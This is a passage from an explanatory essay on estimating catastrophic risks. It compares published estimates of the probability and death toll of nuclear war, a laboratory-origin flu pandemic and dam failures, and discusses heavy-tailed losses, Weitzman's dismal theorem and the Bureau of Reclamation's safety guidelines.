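The range for the third step comes from estimates by people who took part in the 1962 crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman gave the optimists less weight because of what they did not know. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and according to a crew member, one captain ordered his made ready before another officer dissuaded him. Soviet forces on the island also had battlefield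 nuclear weapons to use against an American invasion, which most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured. Kennedy did not know about these weapons either, so his higher estimate was no better informed than Bundy's. These discoveries are a reason to think that Kennedy and his advisers all underestimated the danger, but we cannot work out from them by how much.

Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war, and adding routes can only raise the total. This would be correct if the estimates for the Cuban route were sound, but they could be too high. Using Bundy's 1% for the third step, for example, lowers the bottom of the range from 0.02% to 0.002%.

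Hellman's first two steps multiply three initiating events in 50 years by one crisis in three events. The number of initiating events cancels out, so the 2% annual rate is based on a single crisis in 50 years. That is statistically compatible with annual rates from about 0.1% to 9.5% (a 90% interval). The handout allows for 1% or 4%, a narrower range than the data alone can justify.

On the other hand, Hellman tried not to sound alarmist. He notes that Kennedy may have meant full-scale war when he gave his odds, since Kennedy told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. If so, the fourth step counts the same uncertainty twice, and the range should be 0.2% to 1%.

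### Why did he change method?

Hellman has since replaced the chain with a simpler argument, in which he estimates only the nearest power of ten. A probability of 10% a year is too high, because the world would have been extremely lucky to last this long. He considers 0.1% too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war became likely. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, those 1,000 years would bring about fifteen more, and he finds it hard to believe that all of them would end peacefully. This leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from about 0.3% to 3%. Over an 85-year life, that range gives a 25% to 92% chance of seeing a nuclear war.

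Hellman gives several reasons for the change. James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory persuaded him that a rough estimate was more suitable at this stage, and that a full risk assessment would need great care to keep biases out. Hellman would now merge the first two steps into one rate of major crises, because fewer numbers leave fewer places for error or unconscious bias. He also wants to be as accurate as possible, whereas in 2008 he deliberately chose cautious figures. Finally, he thinks he doesn't need greater precision to judge whether the risk is acceptable. A failure rate of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable and 1% would not, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three, or even ten, could still be accurate enough.

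His upper limit is better supported than his lower limit, because the absence of a war so far is evidence for it, subject to the reservation about survivors. The lower limit depends on how likely a crisis like that of 1962 is to end in war. If such crises come once in 66 years and are the only source of risk, an annual probability of 0.1% implies that each has a 6.6% chance of ending in war. Anyone who rejects 0.1% as too low must think the chance is higher than that. Kennedy did, but Bundy thought it was lower. At Bundy's odds, fifteen crises would have only a 14% chance of producing a war, and the annual probability would be about 0.015%.

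Crises of this kind also don't quite account for Hellman's 1% a year. Kennedy's odds, between one in three and even, give an annual probability of 0.5% to 0.8%. To reach 1% from such crises alone, two out of three would have to end in nuclear war. The rest of the risk must come from other sources, such as lesser crises, a war between India and Pakistan that draws in other countries, or false alarms. These could make up the difference, but the simple argument includes no estimate of how much they add.

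Over ten years, Hellman has informally asked about 1,000 people whether 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low for the annual probability of nuclear war, and the vast majority agreed with both. Their agreement shows that the argument is persuasive, but it is weak evidence about the probability itself, because most of them presumably knew less about nuclear war than he does.

### False alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a model to estimate the probability that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a missile attack and launches its own missiles in response. Unlike full-scale war in general, this narrower event has precursors that the military counted.

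In the American warning system, a signal from one type of sensor leads to a first conference, at which operators look for an innocent explanation. If a second type of sensor appears to confirm the signal, they call a threat assessment conference. They hold a missile attack conference, at which the president decides whether to launch, only if the evidence still looks convincing. Each year between 1977 and 1983, operators held 43 to 255 conferences of the first type and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. As far as is publicly known, the United States has never held a missile attack conference. Russia came closest in 1995, when its warning system picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket and its leaders considered how to respond.

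Barrett and colleagues join these steps in a fault tree. They treat each type of false alarm as a Poisson process, in which alarms arrive at random at a constant average rate, as the formula P = 1 − exp(−λt) assumes. For each type, they multiply the rate of false alarms by the probability that an alarm reaches the leaders and the probability that the leaders then launch. They add the results for all types to get the rate of mistaken launches.

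Time is important in the model because operators could explain most false alarms if they had a little longer. If an alarm takes y minutes to explain on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unexplained at the deadline is exp(−w/y). If y is two minutes and leaders have ten minutes to decide, fewer than 1% of alarms would remain unexplained. But a missile from a submarine close to the coast might leave almost no time to decide, and nearly all alarms would then remain unexplained at the deadline.

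Barrett and colleagues also treat false alarms as more dangerous during a crisis. Their model requires signals from two types of sensor before leaders consider a launch in quiet times, but assumes that a single unexplained signal may be enough in a crisis. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, each country would have about eight of these low-level alarms during a three-week crisis.

They then ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges of plausible values. The mean annual probability of a mistaken launch was 2%, the median was 0.9%, and the 90% interval ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never launch outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the interval ran from 0.001% to 5%, with the upper end 5,000 times the lower.

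Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about whether a leader would launch. There are several years of data on alarms but almost none on what presidents do when they believe missiles are on their way. Barrett and colleagues estimate such a probability by treating all values as equally likely at first, then adjusting for the occasions when nothing happened. After n such occasions, the average probability of a launch the next time is 1/(n + 2), so one decision not to launch gives a probability of one in three. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it is a high figure to base on a single case, the Norwegian rocket incident.

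When Barrett and colleagues assume fewer past false alarms, their estimate of the annual probability falls by less than one would expect, because each alarm that ended safely had also counted as evidence that the system works. They acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, while the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

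Their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but this is weak confirmation because they took the probability of a crisis from his work, with 2% a year as the most likely value. His figure also covers all causes of nuclear war, while theirs covers only false alarms. They also compared their result with the 37 years without a nuclear war from 1975 to 2012. By the rule of three, a mean above 8% a year would have been suspect. Models with means of 2% and 0.002% would both pass this test easily.

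### Surveys and the National Academies

When no model is convincing, analysts ask experts for an estimate. Barrett and colleagues used a survey in which Senator Richard Lugar asked national security specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and the most common was 5%. Most respondents expected the attacker to be a terrorist group rather than a state. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design pushed the answers upwards.

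For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) how likely an event was in which nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people. The median specialist gave a 5% chance of this by 2045, and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.25% and 0.05% a year, both below Hellman's range. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, so their record is weak evidence that they can distinguish a probability of 0.05% a year from one of 0.5%.

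In 2019 the US Congress ordered a study of how analysts should assess such risks. The following year Hellman, in the comments quoted above, asked the study committee to say how great the risk of nuclear war was and whether it was acceptable. The committee's first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), answers neither question because the committee did no risk analysis of its own. The committee concluded that there was too little direct evidence to estimate the probability empirically, and that the dangers depend on the intentions and perceptions of people who adapt to one another. A second National Academies report found many government analyses of particular nuclear risks but few of the overall risk.

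The National Academies committee was sceptical about a single overall number, which it wrote "may have little or no policy relevance", especially if decision makers are unwilling to consider the uncertainty around it. It described Hellman's order-of-magnitude approach as intuitive but not yet widely tested. The committee saw more value in comparing options and in narrower questions, such as how reliable a detector is or which facilities to inspect. It added that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones, and easier to explain.

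Barrett and colleagues used the false-alarm model to calculate what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time. The median annual probability fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. If they had overestimated a leader's willingness to launch by a factor of ten, both figures would be about ten times too high, but moving the submarines away would still cut the risk by about two thirds. The comparison is less reliable when the two sides might react to the change, for example if one of them used the agreement to prepare a surprise attack from close range.

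A government can't use an overall range of 0.3% to 3% a year to decide where to send its submarines, but the range is enough to reject the claim that nuclear war is as unlikely as a giant asteroid impact. The evidence does not fix the bottom of the range, which is its weak point. The record of years without a nuclear war limits the annual probability to a few per cent, but someone who thinks that leaders will nearly always step back from a crisis can defend a figure well under 0.1%. The history of near misses makes that view harder to hold but does not refute it.

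### Could a laboratory start a pandemic?

A dispute over influenza research shows how widely two estimates can differ even when both multiply the probabilities of the same kinds of steps. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans. The failure event is a pandemic that would start if such a virus infected a laboratory worker and spread. As far as anyone knows, no virus altered in this way has caused a pandemic.

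The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the probability of a pandemic starting with an infected laboratory worker in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They began with American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, which had reported four infections among their workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simulations of outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that a single infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would spread out of control. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. If ten laboratories worked with such a virus for ten years, the chance of a pandemic would be between 1% and 10%.

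Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the American figures did not apply to his laboratory. His staff handled the virus in sealed cabinets, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and could receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after an accident. Allowing for these precautions, he calculated that the research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, or less than about 3 in 100 billion per year. This is at least three million times lower than the estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby.

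Nearly all the disagreement is about how far the infection rate in ordinary laboratories applies to the Rotterdam laboratory, and how much each extra precaution reduces the risk. Chance variation in the infection record cannot explain the gap, since four infections in 2,000 laboratory-years are compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.45%, less than a sevenfold range. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the chance of uncontrolled spread adds a factor of twelve to the range.

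Fouchier has a point about the comparison, because the American laboratories worked with many different organisms under varying conditions, and a laboratory with sealed cabinets should have fewer infections. Owners of nuclear plants argue similarly that an accident elsewhere is weak evidence about their own reactor. But to lower the probability three-million-fold, he would need six or seven precautions that each cut the risk by a factor of ten and fail independently. Some of them clearly do not fail independently, since a worker who doesn't notice an exposure, or hides it, will not be given antiviral drugs or quarantined, and one mistake therefore defeats both precautions. The same common-cause problem made four diesel generators less reliable than they looked.

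The clean record isn't enough to choose between the two estimates either. If a laboratory has worked for 20 years without starting a pandemic, the rule of three shows only that its annual probability is below about 15%. Infections among workers are more informative because they are precursors to a pandemic and some have happened. Based on those infections, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary laboratory, but probably too high for a very careful one. Even if Rotterdam's precautions cut the risk a thousandfold, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would still be more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. His figure is so small that the chance of a mistake in the calculation matters more than the result.

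## How is severity estimated, and when can it not be bounded?

Hellman estimated how likely a nuclear war is, but not how many people it would kill. Published estimates of the deaths range from none to everyone alive, according to the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon's abstract for *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), a talk at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Part of this range comes from the definition of the failure event, since "nuclear war" covers both a single explosion in a remote area and an exchange of thousands of warheads. Scouras, in *Reflections*, notes that some nuclear wars would kill 10,000 people or fewer and others a billion or more. The rest comes from disagreement about the effects of the same war.

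Analysts estimate severity with a consequence model, which assumes the failure has happened and traces the resulting harm step by step. Level 3 of a reactor study does this for a release of radioactive material. A model of nuclear war has more steps, and several of them depend on what governments and survivors would do.

### From warheads to famine

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, sets out the steps from the choice of weapons and targets, through fires, smoke and cooling, to the effects on crops and finally on people. The committee proposed four war scenarios for modellers to use, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It assumed that countries would fire only half their stockpiles and keep the rest for defence against other countries. The report contains no death toll because the committee ran no models of its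 own and radioactive fallout was outside its task.

One research team modeled the whole chain of effects by joining a climate model to models of crops and fisheries. The first five wars it simulated are between India and Pakistan, and the last is mainly between the United States and Russia.

| Warheads on cities | Yield of each, in kilotons | Direct deaths | Soot high in the atmosphere, in tonnes | People without food two years later |
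|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 27 million | 5 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 52 million | 16 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 97 million | 27 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 127 million | 37 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 164 million | 47 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 150 million | 5.3 billion |

Direct deaths are the easiest to calculate, because they depend mainly on the size of the explosion and the number of people near it. They don't rise in proportion to the number of warheads. The first war kills 270,000 people per warhead and the last about 80,000, although the last war's warheads are nearly seven times as powerful. This is probably because there are too few very crowded targets for all the warheads in a large war.

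The modeller next estimates how much soot rises above the weather by multiplying the area that burns, the fuel on each square metre, the share of the fuel that burns, the share of burnt fuel that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that rises that high. Suppose that 100 fires each cover 10 square kilometres, with 200 kg of fuel per square metre. If half the fuel burns and 2% of that becomes soot, the fires produce 2 million tonnes of soot. If 80% of it rises above the weather, 1.6 million tonnes stay up for years. If only 5% does, 100,000 tonnes stay up, and rain soon washes out the rest.

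Soot that stays in the atmosphere cools the ground by absorbing sunlight. In the team's simulations, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C after the smallest war and by almost 15°C after the largest. Calories from the world's main crops fall by 7% over the first five years after the smallest war, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years after the largest.

To estimate deaths from the size of harvests, the team assumed that stored food would run out in the first year, that countries would stop trading food, and that farmers would divert half of their animal feed to humans. Each country would then give 1,911 kilocalories a day each to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. The last column of the table shows how many people would get nothing.

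These assumptions affect the toll as much as the weather does. When the team stopped trade but left out the soot, about 5% of the world's population, some 350 million people, could not be fed. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the calculation without soot left all the feed to the animals. If countries instead shared food equally, ate all the grain they now feed to animals and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. For the same war and the same harvests, the number of people without food therefore ranges from about zero to 2.5 billion.

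The model also leaves out factors that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause water, power and financial systems to fail far from the explosions, but nobody has reliably estimated how much harm those failures would do.

The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* cites the team's results as showing that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. Both figures are for larger wars than those the National Academies proposed. Reaching 2 billion deaths requires at least 250 warheads of 100 kilotons, while the committee's regional war has 150 warheads. Reaching 5 billion requires 4,400 warheads, compared with 2,000 in the committee's largest war.

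### The dispute over nuclear winter

Scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter", years of cold and darkness severe enough to ruin harvests. The modern dispute is about a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, found that cooling and reduced rainfall would last for years. In their simulation, sunlight heated the smoke, which rose into the high stratosphere, where it dispersed slowly.

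Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, then simulated the fires as well as the climate in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). Their simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain could remove it, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes at 9 to 13 km in their climate model, the cooling was similar to that in earlier work. The two sides therefore largely agree about how soot at that height affects the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city.

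A team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got a result between the two. For *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), the team modelled individual smoke plumes and fed the soot into a global climate model. ZME Science reports that simulated fires in dense city centres cooled the climate by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires confined to suburbs had little or no effect. The severity of the same 100 explosions would then depend on how much there is to burn where they occur.

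More recent work has not settled the matter. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reported on a University of Exeter simulation of a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, and the disruption lasted about six years. However, the simulation began with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, and the two sides disagree about whether that much would get there.

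Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement, though he does not regard the other side as politically neutral either. These suspicions are a reason to check the assumptions about fuel and fire, but they aren't evidence of how high the smoke would rise. The Livermore result also fits the pattern poorly, since it came from a weapons laboratory and included substantial cooling.

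The National Academies committee did not choose between the groups. It considered the climate step relatively well understood and found the largest uncertainties in the fires and in society's response. Past city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials have changed and nobody knows how well rubble burns. The committee also stressed that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. If four quantities could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of about nine if the errors were independent, and by a factor of 81 if they all went the same way. The committee recommended that different groups run their models on the same inputs to show where the results diverge. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

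### Four meanings of "cannot be bounded"

Scouras (2019) concluded in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that we can estimate only lower bounds on the consequences of nuclear war, and that the true consequences may be much worse. The claim that severity "cannot be bounded" may mean this or one of three other things.

In Scouras's case there is a maximum, but nobody knows what it is. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the immediate toll cannot exceed eight billion. That limit is useless for comparing hazards because it is the same for all of them. To defend a smaller upper limit, an analyst would have to show that the smoke could not rise high enough, or that countries would keep trading food. Research can in principle supply that evidence.

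Losses are heavy-tailed when very large events are rare but still common enough to dominate the average. In the extreme case, the average is infinite even though the loss from every event is finite. More data may make this clearer, but it will not make the average of the observed losses converge.

Some people regard extinction as infinitely bad, or as worse than any number of ordinary deaths. This is a value judgement that modelling smoke or crops cannot test. Someone who counts only the people now alive gets a finite loss of eight billion deaths. Scouras calls the consequences of extinction incalculable because they include everyone who would have lived later. If the loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero also gives infinity, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has the same expected loss as a one-in-ten chance. Treating extinction as worse than any number of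 ordinary deaths, but not as infinitely bad, avoids this problem because hazards can still be ranked by their probability of causing it.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear war belongs in this category. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth, and the 2025 review describes direct extinction as unlikely. Toon notes that an asteroid impact 66 million years ago had physically similar but more extreme effects and wiped out about 75% of known species. The comparison shows that sudden darkness and cold can cause mass extinction, but not that a nuclear war would produce enough of either. For anyone who assigns extinction an infinite loss, even a small probability of it outweighs everything else.

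Finally, harm may come through a mechanism nobody has thought of. Scouras gives examples from nuclear weapons. Fallout was not expected to be a major effect of the bombs dropped on Japan. A high-altitude test in 1962, Starfish Prime, produced an unexpectedly large electromagnetic pulse and gradually destroyed the commercial satellites in low orbit. Concern that nuclear explosions could damage the ozone layer came in the 1970s, and the public first heard of nuclear winter in 1983. If the famine figures in the table are roughly right, an analyst in 1980 who counted only direct deaths would have missed at least nine tenths of the toll.

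The history also includes false alarms. In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that this was virtually impossible. Past surprises show that a careful model of the known steps can miss the largest step, though they do not prove that there is another surprise to come.

### When the average is infinite

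The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest toll that counts as an event, the probability that an event kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent α measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. An event ten times as large is 10^α times less likely, so the distribution is a straight line with slope −α on the logarithmic axes of an F-N curve.

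The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. If we divide the tolls into bands, each ten times as high as the one before, each band contributes 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the band below it. When α is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the last, so the total is finite, but when α is 0.8, each adds about 1.6 times as much, so the total grows without limit.

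A cap makes the mean finite again. If no event can kill more than H people, the mean is

α m^α (H^(1 − α) − m^(1 − α)) / [(1 − α)(1 − (m/H)^α)]

The formula holds for any α except 1. With a minimum of 1,000 deaths, it gives the following results:

| Tail exponent | Mean deaths, capped at 1 million | Mean deaths, capped at 8 billion | Mean deaths, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
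| 1.2 | 4,500 | 5,800 | 6,000 |
| 0.8 | 12,000 | 92,000 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 32,000 | 2.8 million | infinite |

The cap hardly affects the mean when the exponent is 2. When the exponent is 0.8, raising the cap from 1 million to 8 billion deaths raises the mean from about 12,000 to about 92,000 deaths, while the median stays at about 2,400. With the higher cap, only one event in 250 kills more than a million people, but these events account for 87% of the mean. A record of 50 events has an 82% chance of containing no event that large, so its average would usually be far below the true mean.

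When the National Academies released their report, the committee advised researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This advice is sensible if the extreme cases assume arsenals that no longer exist. But if severity has a heavy tail, leaving out a plausible extreme case may exclude most of the expected loss.

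Some real disasters seem to have tails this heavy. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset fitted a Pareto tail to battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and got an exponent of about 0.53. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined 72 epidemics over some 2,500 years, and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.6. Both exponents are well below 1, which, taken literally, means that the expected toll of the next large war or epidemic is infinite.

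An epidemic cannot kill more than the eight billion people alive, so the true mean death toll must be finite, as Cirillo and Taleb agree. In an earlier paper on violent conflict, they stretched the scale of death tolls near the population limit so that they could fit an ordinary heavy tail, then converted the result back to the original scale. The mean was finite, but for large wars it was considerably higher than the average of the recorded tolls.

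The objection therefore shows that the mean is finite but doesn't give a reliable estimate of it. At Clauset's exponent, raising the cap tenfold roughly triples the mean, so the estimate depends on how far the straight line continues. The largest war in his data, the Second World War, has about 17 million battle deaths, and eight billion is nearly 500 times that. Wars might stop growing well before they reach that size because one side surrenders or runs out of soldiers. On the other hand, nuclear weapons might make the largest wars more common than the old record suggests. The record contains no evidence that could decide between these two possibilities.

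A heavy tail makes the expected annual loss unreliable, because calculating it requires the mean severity. It has much less effect on estimates of how often wars begin, or how often one kills more than a million people, because neither requires the mean.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a loss can have an infinite expected value even if the amount people can lose is limited. His result, called the dismal theorem, is about how much society should give up today to have slightly more to consume in a future that might be disastrous.

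The argument starts from the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich. A common assumption is that its value is c^(−η), where c is consumption as a share of today's level and η is a positive number that sets how steeply the value rises as consumption falls. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth.

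Weitzman then considered how likely such falls are. If the logarithm of future consumption followed a normal distribution of known width, extreme falls would become improbable fast enough to keep the expected value of an extra dollar finite. But analysts have to estimate the width from limited data, and averaging over the widths that fit gives a distribution with much heavier tails. If the chance of k tenfold falls in a row is proportional to 1/k⁴, for example, it drops by a factor of five between two falls and three, but by a factor of only 1.5 between nine and ten. The value of an extra dollar rises a hundredfold with each fall, so its expected value grows without limit as more falls are included. Society should then be willing to pay any amount today to carry a little consumption into that future.

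Weitzman limited how far consumption could fall, using a figure for how much society values its survival, and showed that the result grows without limit as that figure rises. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change may depend mainly on how the analyst treats the worst cases, about which the least is known.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important, but argued that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would sacrifice nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of total ruin, such as from an asteroid. No society behaves like this, and without that condition the result is no longer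 infinite.

Nordhaus's objection to the infinite result is convincing, but Weitzman's worry about the worst cases still holds. If consumption can't fall below 1% of today's level, an extra dollar is never worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today. If the floor is 0.01%, the limit is 100 million times. Both floors give a finite answer, but the analyst has little evidence for choosing one, as with the cap on deaths.

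### What if severity and probability depend on each other?

Even when both quantities are finite, averaging them separately can give the wrong mean loss. Suppose calm and tense years are equally common. In a calm year, a failure event has a 0.1% chance of happening and would kill 100 people. In a tense year, it has a 10% chance and would kill a million. The true mean loss is half of 0.001 × 100 plus half of 0.1 × 1,000,000, or about 50,000 deaths a year. Multiplying the average probability (5.05%) by the average severity (about 500,000 deaths) gives only about 25,000.

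The missing half is the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Writing p for a year's failure probability and s for its severity:

mean of (p × s) = (mean of p) × (mean of s) + covariance of p and s

The error can be far larger when dangerous years are rare. If only one year in a hundred is tense, the true mean loss is about 1,000 deaths a year, but multiplying the average probability by the average severity gives about 20. This case is closer to nuclear war, because much of the risk may come from rare crises like the one in 1962.

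The mistake was to average severity over all years instead of over the failure events. In the first example, about 99% of failure events occur in tense years, so the mean severity of an actual failure is about 990,000 deaths. Multiplying that by 5.05% gives the correct 50,000. Analysts can therefore still estimate severity and probability separately if they estimate severity for the conditions in which failures occur. For a nuclear war, that probably means a crisis, with forces on alert and leaders short of time.

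Deterrence creates a harder problem, because the expected severity of a war affects its probability. A government that expects terrible retaliation is less likely to attack. To keep the probability of war low, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, wanted to be able to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry even after a surprise attack. Scouras argues that cutting arsenals could therefore make the worst war less deadly but more likely, and that we often don't know whether the overall effect would be good.

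Suppose nuclear war has an annual probability of 1% and would kill a billion people, so the expected loss is 10 million deaths a year. An agreement that halved the death toll would reduce the expected loss only if the annual probability stayed below 2%. The methods in the previous section cannot distinguish 1% from 2%, so nobody could check afterwards whether the agreement had helped.

It is not clear how much destruction a country must threaten to deter an attack. Scouras notes that Kennedy decided against bombing the missile sites in Cuba partly because even one surviving missile might destroy an American city. If the threat to one city is enough, countries could eliminate most of today's warheads without making war more likely. But Scouras thinks it is dangerous to assume that a small arsenal would always deter an enemy with a much larger one. The Cuban crisis is weak evidence for either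 view because it is only one case.

Leaders also respond to the severity they expect, which may differ from the true severity. According to Scouras, the US Department of Defense ignores nuclear winter in its planning but argues that the prospect of it strengthens deterrence. Nuclear winter can deter only leaders who believe in it. Some climate scientists call a first strike "self-assured destruction", because smoke from the enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests. If they are right but governments don't believe them, the famine would make a war more severe without making it less likely.

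For this reason, an analyst who compares two nuclear policies has to estimate both the probability and the death toll under each policy, accounting for how the other side would respond. The analyst can't take the probability from one study and change only the death toll. A dam owner has an easier task, because a better evacuation plan saves lives without making the dam more likely to break.

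## What limits are set when severity can be estimated?

The Bureau of Reclamation owns 360 dams and dikes in the American West whose failure could endanger people downstream. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set a guideline of 1 in 10,000 for the annual probability of failure and another of 0.001 deaths a year for the expected loss of life, which the bureau calls annualized life loss. When a dam exceeds either figure, the bureau has a stronger reason to repair it, or at least to study it further.

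### How does the bureau estimate the two quantities?

A team of engineers writes an account of each way the dam could fail. In one of the bureau's examples, water seeps through cracked rock under one end of the dam and carries soil away until the crest collapses. The engineers divide each account into steps and multiply their probabilities, as in a reactor event tree. Specialists calculate beforehand how often a flood or earthquake of a given size will strike. There is seldom any record of how the dam would respond, so the team starts each remaining step at 50%, or at a frequency from past incidents, and adjusts the figure as it discusses the evidence. Critics object that this relies on fallible judgement. The bureau replies that an error of a factor of two or three should have little effect on its decisions.

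The Bureau of Reclamation's *RCEM* (2015) estimates a flood's death toll by multiplying the number of people in its path by a fatality rate. It bases this rate on about 60 past floods. The rate depends mainly on how much warning people get and on the depth of the water multiplied by its speed. Half an hour may be enough warning for a small town, but a large city may need many hours. None of the past floods suddenly covered a very large city, so the method has the least support where the toll could be highest.

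The bureau then multiplies the probability of each accident path by its death toll and adds up the results. A worked example in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) has four paths. Two would each kill about 34 people and have a combined probability of about 0.3% a year. The other two would each kill 225 and have a combined probability of about 1 in 70,000 a year. The sum is about 0.1 deaths a year, which is a hundred times the guideline. The estimate ranges from 0.005 to 1.6 deaths a year, but even the lowest figure is about five times the guideline, so a more precise estimate would not change the conclusion that the dam needs attention.

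### Two dams

If a failure would kill ten people, the two guidelines coincide, because 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001. For lower tolls the failure-probability guideline is stricter, and for higher tolls the life-loss guideline is. Each of these two invented dams meets one guideline and exceeds the other:

| | Dam in a remote valley | Dam above a town |
|---|---|---|
| Annual failure probability | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
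| Deaths if it fails | 1 | 200 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Failure-probability guideline | exceeds it fivefold | meets it |
| Life-loss guideline | meets it | exceeds it tenfold |

The owner of the remote dam has to strengthen it, while the owner of the other dam could meet the life-loss guideline with a warning system that cut the death toll from 200 to 20.

If the Bureau of Reclamation looked only at life loss, it would allow a dam that endangered one person to fail once in 1,000 years. Its *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation’s Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) gives several reasons for a separate ceiling on failure probability. Someone who lives just below a dam is in the same danger whether or not they have neighbours. A ceiling protects that person without requiring the bureau to identify the most exposed resident and calculate their individual risk.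 The bureau also thinks that any failure would damage public confidence, even if nobody died.

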